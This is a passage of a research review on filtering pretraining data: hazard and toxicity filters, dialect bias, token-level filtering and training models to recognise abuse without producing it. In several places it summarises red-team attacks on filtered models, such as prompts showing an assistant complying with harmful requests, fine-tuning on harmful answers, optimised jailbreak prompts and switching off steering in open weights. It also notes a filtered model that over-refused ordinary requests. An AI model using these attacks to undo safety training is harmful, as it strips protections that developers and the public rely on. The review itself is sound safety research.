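A second experiment by Maiwald and colleagues is less encouraging. They tested how well their three-billion-parameter models' predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect score. They then trained the filtered model further on measurements from non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On another set of viral measurements, the same training closed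 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed well ahead.

The two results are compatible. A model needs to have seen a protein family to know what its proteins look like, but the ability to judge whether a mutation will damage a protein can partly carry over from other families. If text behaves the same way, a catalogue of harmless soil bacteria is a safer replacement than a general guide to growing viruses in the laboratory, even if neither names a dangerous organism. It may well not, because an article about one virus often states principles that apply to others, which a protein sequence doesn't do.

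Training on biology text can also raise a model's score on a hazard test without teaching it hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite their target papers with false content. One version contained errors a non-expert would miss, and the other was full of irrelevant high-school cell biology. The researchers expected training on these papers to suppress the target knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. Since false papers can't teach correct answers, they suspect that exposure to biology-themed text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

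A small rise in a multiple-choice score after replacement is therefore ambiguous, and the likelihood form of the test is a better indicator. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, so the risk seems specific to text near the target.

### Teaching the reviewer a dialect

For toxicity filters, a second review helps only if the reviewer understands the language it is reading. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried to correct the labels used to train a toxicity classifier. They started with 86,000 labelled tweets. The original labellers had seen only the text of each tweet, not who wrote it or the conversation it came from.

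The researchers assumed that a tweet in African American English (AAE) should get the same label as its equivalent in white-aligned English. They gave the language model GPT-3 four sample translations and had it translate the AAE tweets labeled toxic. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand, they agreed with 84% on average.

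A classifier trained on the corrected labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English (AAE), compared with 16.8% for one trained on the original labels. The researchers also ran both classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their own race.

| Tweets flagged as toxic | African American authors | White authors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
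| Corrected labels | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

Relabelling worked better than the tested alternatives, which kept the original labels and changed the training procedure or the selection of examples. The best of these reduced the false-alarm rate on AAE to 13.7% but barely changed the gap between authors. Relabelling lowered F1 by less than a point, and even that is uncertain because the test labels contain the same bias as the original training labels.

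Zhou and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept and caution strongly against using it in practice. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and language models sometimes add toxicity. In the published examples, some translations also replaced a swear word with a milder one. If such a translation is judged harmless, the reason may be the missing swear word rather than the change in dialect. The researchers recommend having people write the translations and recruiting AAE speakers to label the tweets.

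The approach doesn't extend to slurs and identity words, because replacing one group's name with another's changes what a sentence means. The ordinary classifier also did worst on these words, wrongly flagging 86% of tweets that contained a slur or similar term but were labeled harmless, including reclaimed uses. That figure comes from very few tweets, but it suggests that this kind of classifier would be useless for deciding which reclaimed language to put back.

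### Finding dialect text that was never there

A corpus filter that improved as much as Zhou and colleagues' classifier did would wrongly remove about a quarter fewer AAE pages. That would help, but even restoring every AAE page that the word list removed from C4 would leave the dialect very rare there.

The removed pages are also a skewed sample of African American English (AAE). Deas and colleagues searched C4's AAE documents for runs of eight tokens that matched known hip hop lyrics. They found matches in nearly 15% of the documents before word-list filtering and 12% afterwards, which implies that about a fifth of the removed documents contained matches. Putting all the removed documents back would make AAE more common in C4 but even less like everyday speech.

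A developer who wants everyday AAE therefore needs replacement text from elsewhere. Transcribed conversations are the obvious source, but the collection that Deas and colleagues used contains well under a million words. It might help train or test a filter, but it would be a negligible share of a corpus of several trillion tokens. Repeating it hundreds of times would be a poor solution because the model would memorise a few speakers' conversations.

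Collecting more text in African American English (AAE) raises a question of consent. Deas and colleagues warn that adding AAE text without its speakers' agreement and involvement could expose private information or reinforce a false picture of how they talk. They want speakers to help choose the sources, especially for models meant for medicine or law, where AAE speakers already face worse treatment. Someone who writes a public post for other people to read may still object to its use in training.

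Consent also improves the text, because speakers who contribute knowingly can describe the setting, remove private details and say whether they mind a model imitating them. If some do mind, a developer could use their text only to teach the model to understand the dialect. But volunteers may differ from other speakers, for instance in age or education, so developers would still need to check whether the collection covers the regional and social variety that filters reduce.

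### When a looser filter is enough

The best documented example is DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the categories that worried it most, such as graphic sexual images and hateful imagery. This gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. It was a better remedy than loosening the broad filters alone, because the narrow filters still targeted the worst material.

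The company gives no figures for how many images it kept or how much the bias fell. In an early trial, the people in the pictures users generated were mostly white, young and female, so the model no longer seemed to underrepresent women. But the trial can't show how much the filters contributed, since the results also depended on what users asked for.

The early version could still produce sexualised images, sometimes in response to innocent prompts and particularly when the subject was a woman. OpenAI dealt with this after training by blocking some prompts, checking each finished image with a classifier, and regenerating flagged images while steering the model away from sexual content. On prompts chosen to elicit such images without asking for them, the released system produced them 0.7% of the time.

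A company can rely on these later safeguards only while it runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch them off. The case for loosening a training filter is therefore much stronger for a hosted image generator than for an open-weight model that might help someone make a weapon.

Loosening a quality filter mainly requires more computation. In the experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text only in models with at least 330 million parameters, and only after many passes over the data. For a raw pool of 240 trillion tokens, the paper predicts that filtering will stop helping at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one model, so a developer who can draw on the whole web still has good reason to filter for quality.

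The study also measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, a measure that doesn't show whether they became more abusive. Removing every filter would bring back home inspectors' websites and pages in unfamiliar varieties of English, but also pornography and hate speech. A developer can loosen a quality filter without changing the toxicity filter, and should probably decide on each separately.

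### Specialist corpora for medicine and security

Developers who want a model to know a particular field often continue its pretraining on a large collection of text from that field. This method could also replace removed documents on a large scale, and it improves useful skills. *TheBioCollection* (2026) describes a biology corpus for continued pretraining. After a model was trained on this corpus together with general scientific and web text, its average score on tasks involving small molecules rose from 0.223 to 0.513, and its score for predicting the product of a chemical reaction rose from 0.213 to 0.619.

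That last skill is as useful for making a poison as for making a medicine, and a corpus can teach such dual-use skills even if all its documents are legitimate. The scores measure competence in chemistry, so they can't show whether the training made the model more dangerous.

*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) lists several security models trained in this way, including Foundation-Sec-8B. Its developers trained an existing eight-billion-parameter model on 5.1 billion tokens of selected security text, after which it matched a 70-billion-parameter model on security tasks. Another team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on only 126 million words, and it achieved the best results on three security benchmarks. A developer could evidently restore a lot of lost knowledge with a corpus that is small by pretraining standards.

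The effect of such training on a model's skill at attack is much less clear. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested a model built for programming on the security questions in WMDP and found that it scored no higher than comparable open models. This is mildly reassuring, but a comparison with those models doesn't show how much the specialist training changed the model's own score. Multiple-choice questions are also a weak substitute for attempting a real attack.

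Security may need more replacement text than biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which trains models to treat hazardous sentences differently from others, used only Wikipedia text to preserve harmless knowledge in its biology experiment. For security, it added 4,173 security documents because harmless security knowledge is closer to hazardous knowledge, and the model would otherwise refuse too many legitimate questions. Some of these documents came from the hazardous collection but had no sentence that scored above the threshold, so including them was a small-scale form of reinsertion.

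The missing experiment would continue pretraining a filtered model on a harmless specialist corpus and measure the neighbouring and target abilities before and after. The tests could cover clinical virology and WMDP-Bio for a medical corpus, and repairing and exploiting flaws for a security corpus. O'Brien and colleagues showed that their filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge after further training on Wikipedia, but a hospital adapting an open-weight model is more likely to use medical papers. A corpus the size of Foundation-Sec-8B's would be 17 times as large as the target text used in their longest attack, so even a small share of overlooked hazardous documents could add up to a serious amount.

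## Removing passages instead of whole documents

A filter that keeps or deletes whole documents loses harmless text even when it classifies every passage correctly. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Removing only the lines about the virus would have kept the basketball coverage. Rathi and Radford tested a filter that classifies each token separately, trying to remove medical content while keeping biology.

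This invented paragraph mixes the two subjects:

Penicillium moulds grow on damp bread and release a substance that kills competing bacteria by stopping them from building their cell walls. Doctors prescribe the substance for strep throat, usually for ten days. The moulds spread by spores, which drift on the air until they land on food.

Only the third sentence is clearly medical. A document filter either loses the biology or lets the medical advice in. A token filter can remove the third sentence in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads the sentence but gets no training signal to predict it. With substitution, the filter also replaces each token of the sentence with a special "hidden" token, so the model never sees the words. If each word counts as one token, the options are:

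| Filter | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter, page flagged | Nothing | Nothing |
| Document filter, page not flagged | All 49 words | All 49 words |
| Token filter, loss masking | All 49 words | The 39 words outside the third sentence |
| Token filter, substitution | 39 words and ten placeholders | The same 39 words |

Many pages mix medical and other text. Rathi and Radford found that 77% of the documents in their corpus, FineWeb-Edu, contain at least one medical token, and in 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Not all of the rest was useful, since medical articles also contain many generic phrases like "the study found that". Still, document filters discard some harmless text along with the pages they flag and miss the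 medical text in other pages.

### Labelling single tokens

To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford needed examples with every medical token marked, which are much harder to find than labelled documents. They got these examples using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable topic, such as drug research.

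They used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. Other language models described each feature and judged whether the description was medical, which left 600 features. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one of them, even weakly, so it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

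Running Gemma over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much computation, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because the meaning of a word can depend on what follows it. The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for one built on a larger version of ModernBERT, the kind of model used in O'Brien and colleagues' filter. By the usual rules of thumb, running it over the corpus takes at most about 8% of the computation needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model, and proportionally less for larger models.

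### How much more biology survives

Rathi and Radford first trained models with 521 million parameters, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured each model's performance in medicine and biology by how well it predicted papers in each field. For the same drop in medical performance, token filtering consistently preserved more of the performance in biology than document filtering did.

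They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the damage to medicine as wasted computation:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

At the largest model size, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token substitution and about 30-fold for document filtering. The model trained with token substitution therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For both methods, the slowdown increased with model size.

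The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the 30-fold one. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew with roughly the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown then corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, a third of the size of the smallest model in the series. That figure therefore probably depends on extending the trend line beyond the measured range. A 30-fold slowdown corresponds to about 330 million parameters, well within that range.

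Each filter used the threshold that gave it the best F1, so the two slowdowns also don't show how the filters compare at an equal loss in biology. The experiment with 521-million-parameter models is better evidence that token filtering is more precise.

### What the filtered models answered

The researchers also trained the largest models to answer questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

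The filters differed more on open-ended questions. Rathi and Radford asked the models health questions that people often search for online and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness at least tenfold (a factor of 10 in the paper's text, up to 20 in a figure caption) and made answers three to four times less relevant and coherent. Document filtering did less damage. All the models performed about equally well on ordinary instructions.

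When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking answered "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". When asked how to tell a cold from COVID, several filtered models discussed the temperature outside. The filtered models' answers were fluent and sounded confident, so a developer would have to train such a model to decline medical questions. Token substitution made this training easier.

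Toxicity and hazard filters also remove medical text by accident, so these answers are an extreme case of what such filters could do to a model. A model that has lost only part of its medical text will probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes will be harder to notice than a claim that bullying causes botulism.

### Later tests in 2026

Glarou and Jaggi built their own version of the token filter, with substitution, and compared it with a document filter. The document filter removed 20% of the corpus, while the token filter hid 15% of tokens, or 20% for the largest model. They measured how much each filter raised the models' loss on the correct answers to test questions.

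| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token filter | Biology, document filter | Biology, token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 |

The token filter hurt performance in medicine about twice as much as the document filter did, without removing more text. It also hurt performance in biology about twice as much, so in this comparison it looks stronger but not more selective.

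This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at settings that reduced medical ability equally. Glarou and Jaggi set their document filter to catch 99% of medical documents, and only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. Almost all the additional documents that a lower threshold would have removed were non-medical. With the document filter, matching the token filter's effect on medicine would probably have meant losing much more biology, though Glarou and Jaggi didn't test this.

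Their results also complicate the claim that filtering becomes more effective with scale. The document filter's effect on medicine didn't grow with model size, and the token filter's effect grew at the largest size partly because it hid more tokens. Each further improvement takes more compute as models get better, so a constant gap in loss can still mean a growing slowdown, and the trend can look stronger when measured in compute than in loss.

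Other experiments did find that the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, but the largest filtered model scored only 0.071 higher than the smallest filtered one. On other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally with size. According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports the same trend in language models of up to five billion parameters. Both studies left out whole proteins or whole categories of text, so they support the trend for filtering in general but not the advantage of filtering by token.

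In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) compared removing passages with removing whole documents in chess, where a program can label every move correctly. They trained models on recorded games and masked the loss on most replies to check (an attack on the king). For other models, they deleted whole games containing a check until the same share of these replies remained. Deleting games delayed the skill of replying to check 78–87% as much as masking did.

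That difference is small compared with the one between slowdowns of 30 and 7,000. When both methods leave the same share of the target in the training data, it seems to matter little whether a filter works on tokens or on documents. Token filtering probably had such a large advantage in medicine because it removed medical passages from documents that the document filter had kept.

### When the filter misses tokens

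Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. When they flipped some of its decisions at random to add errors, the first added errors did the most harm and later ones did less and less.

A formula from Marosi and Antal suggests why the first missed tokens matter so much. Let *f* be the share of target tokens that stay in training, and let *τ* be how much the rest of the corpus teaches the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. Filtering then multiplies the model's odds of a correct answer by

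(*f* + *τ*) / (1 + *τ*)

In chess, *τ* fell from about 0.15 to 0.015 as the models improved. With these two values, the formula gives:

| Share of target tokens missed | Odds left in a weaker model | Odds left in a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |

In every row, the filter does more damage to the stronger model. But if the filter misses a tenth of the target, the stronger model's odds rise more than sevenfold, while the weaker model's rise less than twofold. A larger model therefore needs a filter with higher recall to get the full benefit. The formula closely predicted the results for chess, and for national capitals in a seven-billion-parameter model. It was much less accurate for several other skills, so these figures are only an illustration.

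Random flips also do less damage than real mistakes, which can be concentrated in one subject. A real classifier might miss an entire specialty whose vocabulary it doesn't recognize, and the model would then learn that specialty almost normally. The classifier might also hide a whole harmless field from the model.

In a large enough model, a low filtering threshold can make up for a poor classifier, though the model then does somewhat worse on other subjects. Labels can also be made cheaply by having a language model label whole sentences or documents and giving every token in them the same label. Token filters trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on finer labels, although the difference grew with scale. Token classifiers trained on a weak classifier's labels outperformed that classifier, while document classifiers trained in the same way did worse than it.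 These results matter for hazards too obscure to have their own features in an autoencoder.

Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. This is consistent with the modest effect of removing security material only from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Moonshot AI did.

### Holes in the text

Replacing passages with placeholders means the model has to learn the surrounding words without their full context. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the token filter raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.06 (about 6% higher perplexity), while document filtering lowered it by 0.02. The missing context may partly explain the increase. Another likely reason is that placeholders take up room in the training text but the model learns nothing from them, whereas a document filter fills that room with other pages.

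Loss masking keeps the context intact, but the model still receives the masked passages as input and may learn to use them. Rathi and Radford found masking less durable than substitution when someone later retrained the model on medical text. Substitution is therefore the better choice for a developer who is releasing a model's weights, and masking for one who cares most about keeping the surrounding text intact.

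Neither method stops a model from learning part of a skill from the rest of its training data. Marosi and Antal also trained chess models on games in which no check ever occurred. When the first check came in a new game, these models ranked the human player's move highest among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, almost as often as fully trained models (68–71%). But they had not learned that a player must respond to check, and they often ranked moves that ignored the attack above legal ones.

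### Is medicine a fair stand-in?

The results depend on where the researchers drew the line between medicine and biology, and on which biology they tested. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or pregnancy. They also removed medical documents and medical tokens from the biology papers in their test. Glarou and Jaggi excluded eight of the 26 subjects in their collection of biology papers, including immunology and microbiology, because these were too close to medicine. Both tests therefore leave out the biology closest to medicine, which a developer filtering for biological weapons would most want to protect.

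The second sentence of the invented paragraph, on how penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls, is both biology and pharmacology, and dividing the text more finely won't settle which it is. Token filtering can preserve harmless passages that share a page with the targeted material, but not dual-use text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

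A real hazard could be easier to filter than medicine if it depends on precise facts from a few specialist papers. But because such a target is rare, most of the hidden tokens could be false alarms. False alarms scattered at random would do little harm. When Marosi and Antal masked as many random chess moves as there were replies to check, the model learned the skill no later. A real filter's false alarms, however, cluster in subjects close to the target.

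Computer security is probably harder than medicine, because an exploit consists largely of ordinary code and there may be no particular tokens that make it dangerous. The nearest evidence comes from programming, where Marosi and Antal trained a seven-billion-parameter model with only 3% of the usual documents on the programming language Rust. On a set of short programming tasks, 18% of its answers still compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

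No published experiment seems to have used token filtering to remove a real hazard during full pretraining. Chen and colleagues filtered real weapons text, but removed whole documents. *Mark, Don't Erase* marks hazardous sentences instead of removing them, and it starts from models of up to 14 billion parameters that have already finished pretraining. A direct test would repeat Chen and colleagues' experiment with a token filter and measure immunology and microbiology separately.

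Toxicity filters could use the same method, but it would suit only some of the text they remove. Hiding a quoted slur would save the rest of a court report, but hiding the crude words on a pornographic page would still leave the page pornographic. Hiding a reclaimed slur would remove the usage that a developer might want the model to understand. If the classifier mistakes African American English for abuse, a token filter could keep the page but still hide the words and constructions that distinguish the dialect.

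## Learning to recognise harmful text without learning to produce it

A toxicity filter can harm a model even when every document it removes is abusive, because the model loses examples that would have taught it to recognise abuse. Companies use language models to moderate comments, and a chatbot has to notice that a message is abusive before it can respond sensibly. Reweighting, replacement and finer filtering don't bring those examples back, because they all aim to restore harmless text.

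### How much recognition a filter removes

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how much of their ability to recognise toxic text models lose when such text is filtered from their pretraining data. They used models with 1.5 billion parameters and a version of C4 made without its usual word-list filter, from which they removed documents that the Perspective classifier scored above various toxicity thresholds. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested how well it could tell new examples apart.

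| Text removed from C4 | Share of text kept | Recognition, Social Bias Frames | Recognition, DynaHate round 4 | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic documents | 92% | 93.2 | 85.7 | +16% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 84.2 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 82.8 | −24% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | 89.8 | 81.9 | −35% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 75.6 | −52% |
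| Pages with a word on the C4 list | 79% | 89.8 | 81.8 | −26% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but lowered the model's score on DynaHate by 8.6 points. DynaHate contains examples written to fool hate speech detectors, so a model can't do well on it just by spotting slurs. On Social Bias Frames, a collection of posts labelled for offensiveness, the score fell by less than two points.

Small differences in this table mean little, since the two sets of scores that Longpre and colleagues report for unfiltered C4 differ by up to 1.9 points. The gain from removing the *least* toxic documents may therefore be noise, although it appeared in all four of their recognition tests. The 8.6-point drop is much too large to dismiss as noise. Having less training text doesn't explain the drop either, since a quality filter that discarded more than half of C4 slightly improved recognition.

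The labelled examples did not close the gap, so a developer can't count on repairing it with some extra training at the end. The word list also compares poorly with the classifier, because removing documents that the classifier scored above 0.7 reduced toxic output by almost as much and kept more of the text.

### Easier to correct later

Toxic text in pretraining may also help a developer make the finished model less toxic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with the one-billion-parameter OLMo design on C4, with posts from the anonymous forum 4chan making up between 0% and 25% of the training text. Every model was trained on the same amount of clean text from C4.

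They expected the extra posts to give the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A language model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap. For each concept, Li and colleagues define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|

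Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are directions of length 1, so the result runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1. For example, if the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the one for informal speech, suppressing toxicity will also damage informal speech. In a tiny artificial model, giving a rare pattern more training examples made it less entangled.

The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Li and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to detect toxicity from the activity of individual parts of each model. In the model trained on 25% 4chan text, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than in the model trained on C4 alone. However, more of them were highly accurate, and those probes matter for steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes.

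Without steering, the model trained on 10% toxic text was more toxic than the one trained on clean text, but steering often made it less toxic. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Pretraining text and steering | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
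| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

A fair comparison has to match the models on loss, because stronger steering makes any model worse at predicting text. In the last two rows, where loss is nearly equal, the toxic text helped a great deal on Toxigen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups. It did not help on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts chosen because they tend to elicit toxic continuations. The probes were trained on Toxigen's labelled texts, which may be why steering worked best on that set.

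The better evidence comes from direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After this training, the clean model scored 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts and the model with 10% toxic text scored 13.0, with almost the same loss. Ordinary training on good example answers showed the same pattern, but the difference was only about two points.

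Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to elicit harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded about four times in five on both models. Strong steering reduced the success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the one trained with toxic text. With so few prompts, that gap could be chance, and steering this strong had raised the second model's perplexity by more than 80%. Anyone who downloads the second model can also run it without steering, and it would then be the more toxic of the two.

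### Two results that seem to conflict

O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from Safety Pretraining, a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues. One had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, the other on unfiltered text. In one attack, the researchers wrote prompts that showed an assistant complying with harmful requests and then made a new harmful request. The filtered model was substantially more likely to comply. In another attack, they trained the models on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, and the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. Their biology filter, by contrast, had given strong protection against further training.

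This is weak evidence that filtering makes models worse at recognising harmful text. It comes from a single pair of small models, and the test measured whether they complied with harmful requests, not whether they recognised the requests as harmful. But it suggests that filtering for general harmfulness doesn't reliably make a model harder to misuse.

In apparent contrast, Rathi and Radford found that a model that knew less medicine was easier to train to refuse medical questions. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models, most of which had been trained on data with medical text filtered out, to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model trained with token substitution, which replaces medical passages with placeholders, refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused hardly any more of the ordinary requests.

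The other two filters did not have this advantage. The model trained with loss masking, which still received the medical passages as input, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had barely learned to tell the two apart.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained with substitution easily learns to refuse because it only has to separate words it has learned to predict from words it hasn't. That approach doesn't work for toxicity, because an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words that the model has seen many times in harmless sentences.

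They checked this explanation with linear probes. The probes separated medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the probes did poorly at distinguishing neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. A filtered model can therefore learn to refuse all medical requests, but it would probably be hard to train it to refuse only the dangerous ones.

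### Knowledge and style

O'Brien and colleagues propose that these results differ because filtering works on precise knowledge but not on styles of response. A model can't work out the details of an obscure virus from general text, so removing the few documents that contain them leaves a lasting gap in its knowledge. But being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special information. A model trained only on polite text still learns the words used in abuse, and a few examples in the prompt are enough to elicit it.

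The proposal explains why further training on harmful requests quickly undid the toxicity filter but not the biology filter. But filters do suppress a style when nobody tries to undo them, as in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, where the strictest filter halved toxic output. The proposal is therefore best understood as a claim about how well the protection survives an attack.

It also can't fully explain the refusal results. Rathi and Radford removed the same kind of knowledge in three ways, and only one made refusals easier to teach, so the method of filtering evidently matters as well as the target. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects by applying the same method to dangerous facts and to abuse in otherwise identical models.

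A more useful distinction for recognition may be between spotting a subject and judging how someone uses ordinary language. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model can spot medical text without understanding it. To recognise abuse, a model has to tell a slur in a threat from the same slur in a court report. Telling a vaccine researcher's question from a weapon maker's is a similar problem, because both use the vocabulary of virology. A model with no knowledge of virology might have to refuse both questions.

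*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies a different kind of text, discussions of how AI systems behave and misbehave, and reaches a similar division. It agrees that toxic text can help a model learn what to avoid, but still considers filtering suitable for specific technical subjects. For some cases, it suggests combining three measures: adding more examples of good AI behaviour, putting discussions of misbehaviour into a new context, and filtering out only especially harmful material.

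### Reading abuse without learning to write it

If a model needs to read abuse in order to recognise it, a developer could let it do so without training it to write any. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their version of this idea SLUNG, for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier first labels each sentence, and its tokens take the same label: *l*ᵢ = 1 for risky tokens and *l*ᵢ = 0 for the rest. The model then trains to minimise

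loss = −Σ [ *l*ᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *l*ᵢ) log *p*(*x*ᵢ) ]

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives to token *x*ᵢ after reading everything before it. For harmless tokens, this is the ordinary training loss. For risky tokens, the developer chooses *f*. Masked SLUNG sets *f* to 0, which amounts to loss masking. Unlikelihood SLUNG sets *f* to log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ)), which penalises the model for expecting them.

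| Probability the model gave the token | Ordinary loss | Masked SLUNG, risky token | Unlikelihood SLUNG, risky token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0 | 2.30 |

In both versions, the model still reads the risky tokens and can use them to predict what follows. Suppose a forum post quotes the comment "go back where you came from" and continues, "The moderators deleted this because it was racist." If the classifier flags only the quotation, the model is not trained to write it. But understanding the quotation makes the word "racist" easier to predict, so training still encourages the model to learn what the quotation means.

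Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on roughly the last four billion tokens of OLMo 1B's pretraining. They replaced about 5% of this text with 212 million tokens of Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for Dolma, the model's usual corpus. Most of the Reddit text was not clearly abusive, according to the classifier's scores. About 97 million tokens were in sentences classified as harmless, 81 million in doubtful ones, and only 34 million in sentences rated almost certainly toxic.

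They compared five models:

| Model | Harmless Reddit sentences | Doubtful sentences | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harmless Reddit only | Learns to predict | Absent | Absent |
| All Reddit | Learns to predict | Learns to predict | Learns to predict |
| Masked SLUNG | Learns to predict | Reads only | Reads only |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Learns to predict | Learns to predict | Reads, with a penalty for predicting |

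To measure recognition, the researchers trained linear probes to separate toxic from harmless online comments using each model's internal activity. To measure production, they gave the models 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. They trained each of the four Reddit models three times.

The original model produced the least toxic text and was worst at recognising toxicity. The model trained on all the Reddit text was better at recognising it but produced much more of it than any other model. Both SLUNG models recognised toxicity better than that model did, and their output was far less toxic. Wang and colleagues plot these scores without giving exact figures, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the gains. The SLUNG models kept their advantage after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

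A model trained only on harmless Reddit sentences did not get better at recognising harmful text. It learned to predict the same kind of Reddit text as the masked model, and the main difference was that the masked model also had the surrounding abuse in its input. The masked model's better recognition therefore can't come from familiarity with how people write on Reddit. Li and colleagues' experiment with 4chan does not rule out that explanation.

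Harmless replacement text from the same source therefore cannot repair this loss. Harmless text *about* abuse, such as moderation guidelines that explain coded insults, might do better, but the experiment didn't include any. The harmless sentences were enough for ordinary forum language, however. They reduced perplexity on new, non-toxic Reddit text from 18.8 to 17.2, compared with 17.1 for masked SLUNG.

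### What can go wrong

Masking limits the rise in a model's toxicity but does not prevent it entirely. In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in a training run of one billion. As the amount rose, the masked model got better at recognising toxicity, but its output also became somewhat more toxic. The increase was much smaller than for the model trained to predict everything. Some of it may come from abuse that the classifier had labelled harmless, which the masked model therefore learned to produce.

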